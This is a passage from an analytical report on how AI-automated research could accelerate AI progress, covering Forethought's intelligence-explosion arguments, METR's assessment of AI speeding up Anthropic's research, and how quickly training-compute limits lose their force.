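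Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax." Today's models understand the transformer partly because they trained on millions of human-written explanations of it and programs that use it. If models invent a replacement, there will be no such collection for it. A few papers written by AI wouldn't be enough, because current models need many examples to learn an idea well. Models might therefore match people at research on the old methods but do worse than people at research on the new ones.

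Forethought expects these problems to make an explosion take less than twice as long. The argument depends on the slowdown being about the same at every step. If each doubling takes 50 percent longer than it otherwise would, r doesn't change and the doublings still get faster. But if each new method is harder to learn than the last, the slowdown grows and r falls. To cancel the acceleration, the slowdown would have to grow by about 60 percent per doubling if r is 3, but only 12 percent if r is 1.2. So the conclusion is fairly safe only if r is well above 1.

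Forethought is more worried about an earlier stage, when data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to train on but much less material that shows good judgment about which experiments to run. Forethought treats scale-dependence as a separate and more dangerous bottleneck. If progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve, and Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

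Training time could also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson suppose that each training run takes a fraction k of the previous run's time. If the first run takes two months, any number of runs takes at most 2/(1 − k) months in total, which is 20 months if k is 0.9 and 8 months if k is 0.75. But a developer who uses efficiency gains to shorten training has less left over to improve the model.

*No Second Run* (2026) describes how a team used AI agents to help pretrain a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, on 11.8 trillion tokens. The team couldn't afford to repeat the full run, so the agents worked on tasks they could test cheaply, such as tracing faults in the training code and building tools to collect web pages. After one trillion tokens of training, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot run, 52.0 in the second and 56.8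 in the main run.

That is a large improvement within a three-month project. But the team changed the data and the training recipe together, and people worked alongside the agents, so it is impossible to tell how much the agents contributed. The team also warns that small experiments can mislead when many parts of the process change at once. Reflection AI's ladder of smaller models did predict Beam's final loss, so the warning may apply more to abilities that appear after post-training than to loss.

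### What the laboratories reported in late 2026

The best recent evidence about AI-led research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

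Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, though with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considers these estimates very weak evidence about the company as a whole.

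On the Rosetta Stone scale, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly growth factor of effective compute rather than doubling it. The best models' earlier progress was equivalent to a 26-fold yearly rise in effective compute. At twice that speed, effective compute would grow about 700-fold a year. If actual compute still grew 4.5-fold a year, methods would have to improve about 150-fold a year. At 1.3 times the earlier speed, the low end of METR's overall range, they would have to improve 16-fold a year.

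A rate of 150-fold a year is hard to believe. The calculation assumes that Anthropic had been improving at the average speed of the frontier. It also relies on how much Llama models gained from extra pretraining, which may not hold when most new ability comes from reinforcement learning. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It is reasonable to conclude that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but the evidence doesn't support converting that speedup into a precise rate of algorithmic progress.

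The acceleration also doesn't show that r is above 1 at constant compute, because Anthropic's compute kept growing. AI assistance adds to research effort, which would speed up progress for a while even if r were low.

AI agents working alone had done less well in METR's speedrun experiment, published in July. METR estimated that people become a better use of money than an agent above a budget of about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, both of which are now out of date. By comparison, the human work on the speedrun as a whole was worth around $250,000.

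According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

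METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028.

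Better reporting by AI laboratories would help forecasters. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that no laboratory systematically discloses how much compute it gives to AI-directed experiments or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Forecasters would need both numbers, among others, to estimate r.

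### Limits on training compute

The same rates determine how long a legal limit on training compute stays effective. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 500 times that much. The table shows when a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit, and how low the limit would have to be after five years to remain as strict as it was at the start:

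| Yearly fall in compute | Years until a Grok 4 equivalent fits | Equally strict limit after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24-fold | 29 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1.6-fold | 13 | 10^23 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 10^19 FLOP |

The proposal assumes that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. It concludes that governments would also have to restrict research on AI algorithms, which it admits would normally be a bad idea. Forethought replies that if most past gains depended on scale, limiting scale would slow this fall, leaving less reason to restrict research.

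The slower rows seem more relevant if everyone obeys the limit. The threefold and tenfold rates come from years when training runs kept growing, and the tenfold rate probably also includes gains from distilling increasingly strong models. Under a limit, nobody could train new, larger teacher models, but developers could still distill existing ones, so catch-up might be faster in the first few years than later.

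A single discovery could also use up several years of the margin at once. The roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training equaled about two years of progress at a threefold yearly rate. If automated research led to an explosion, a limit based on compute would become outdated very quickly. Eth and Davidson therefore recommend that governments also monitor the abilities of models that companies use internally.

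Scale-dependence has the opposite implication for plans that let compute grow but try to slow down research. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a proposal under which the largest training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. Forethought doubts that such a plan could keep people from finding scale-dependent methods, which are easier to notice in larger runs. Existing methods would also give larger gains without any new research. If the advantage of mixture of experts over dense models keeps rising by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, as the results of Tian and colleagues imply, it would nearly quadruple over those six orders of magnitude.
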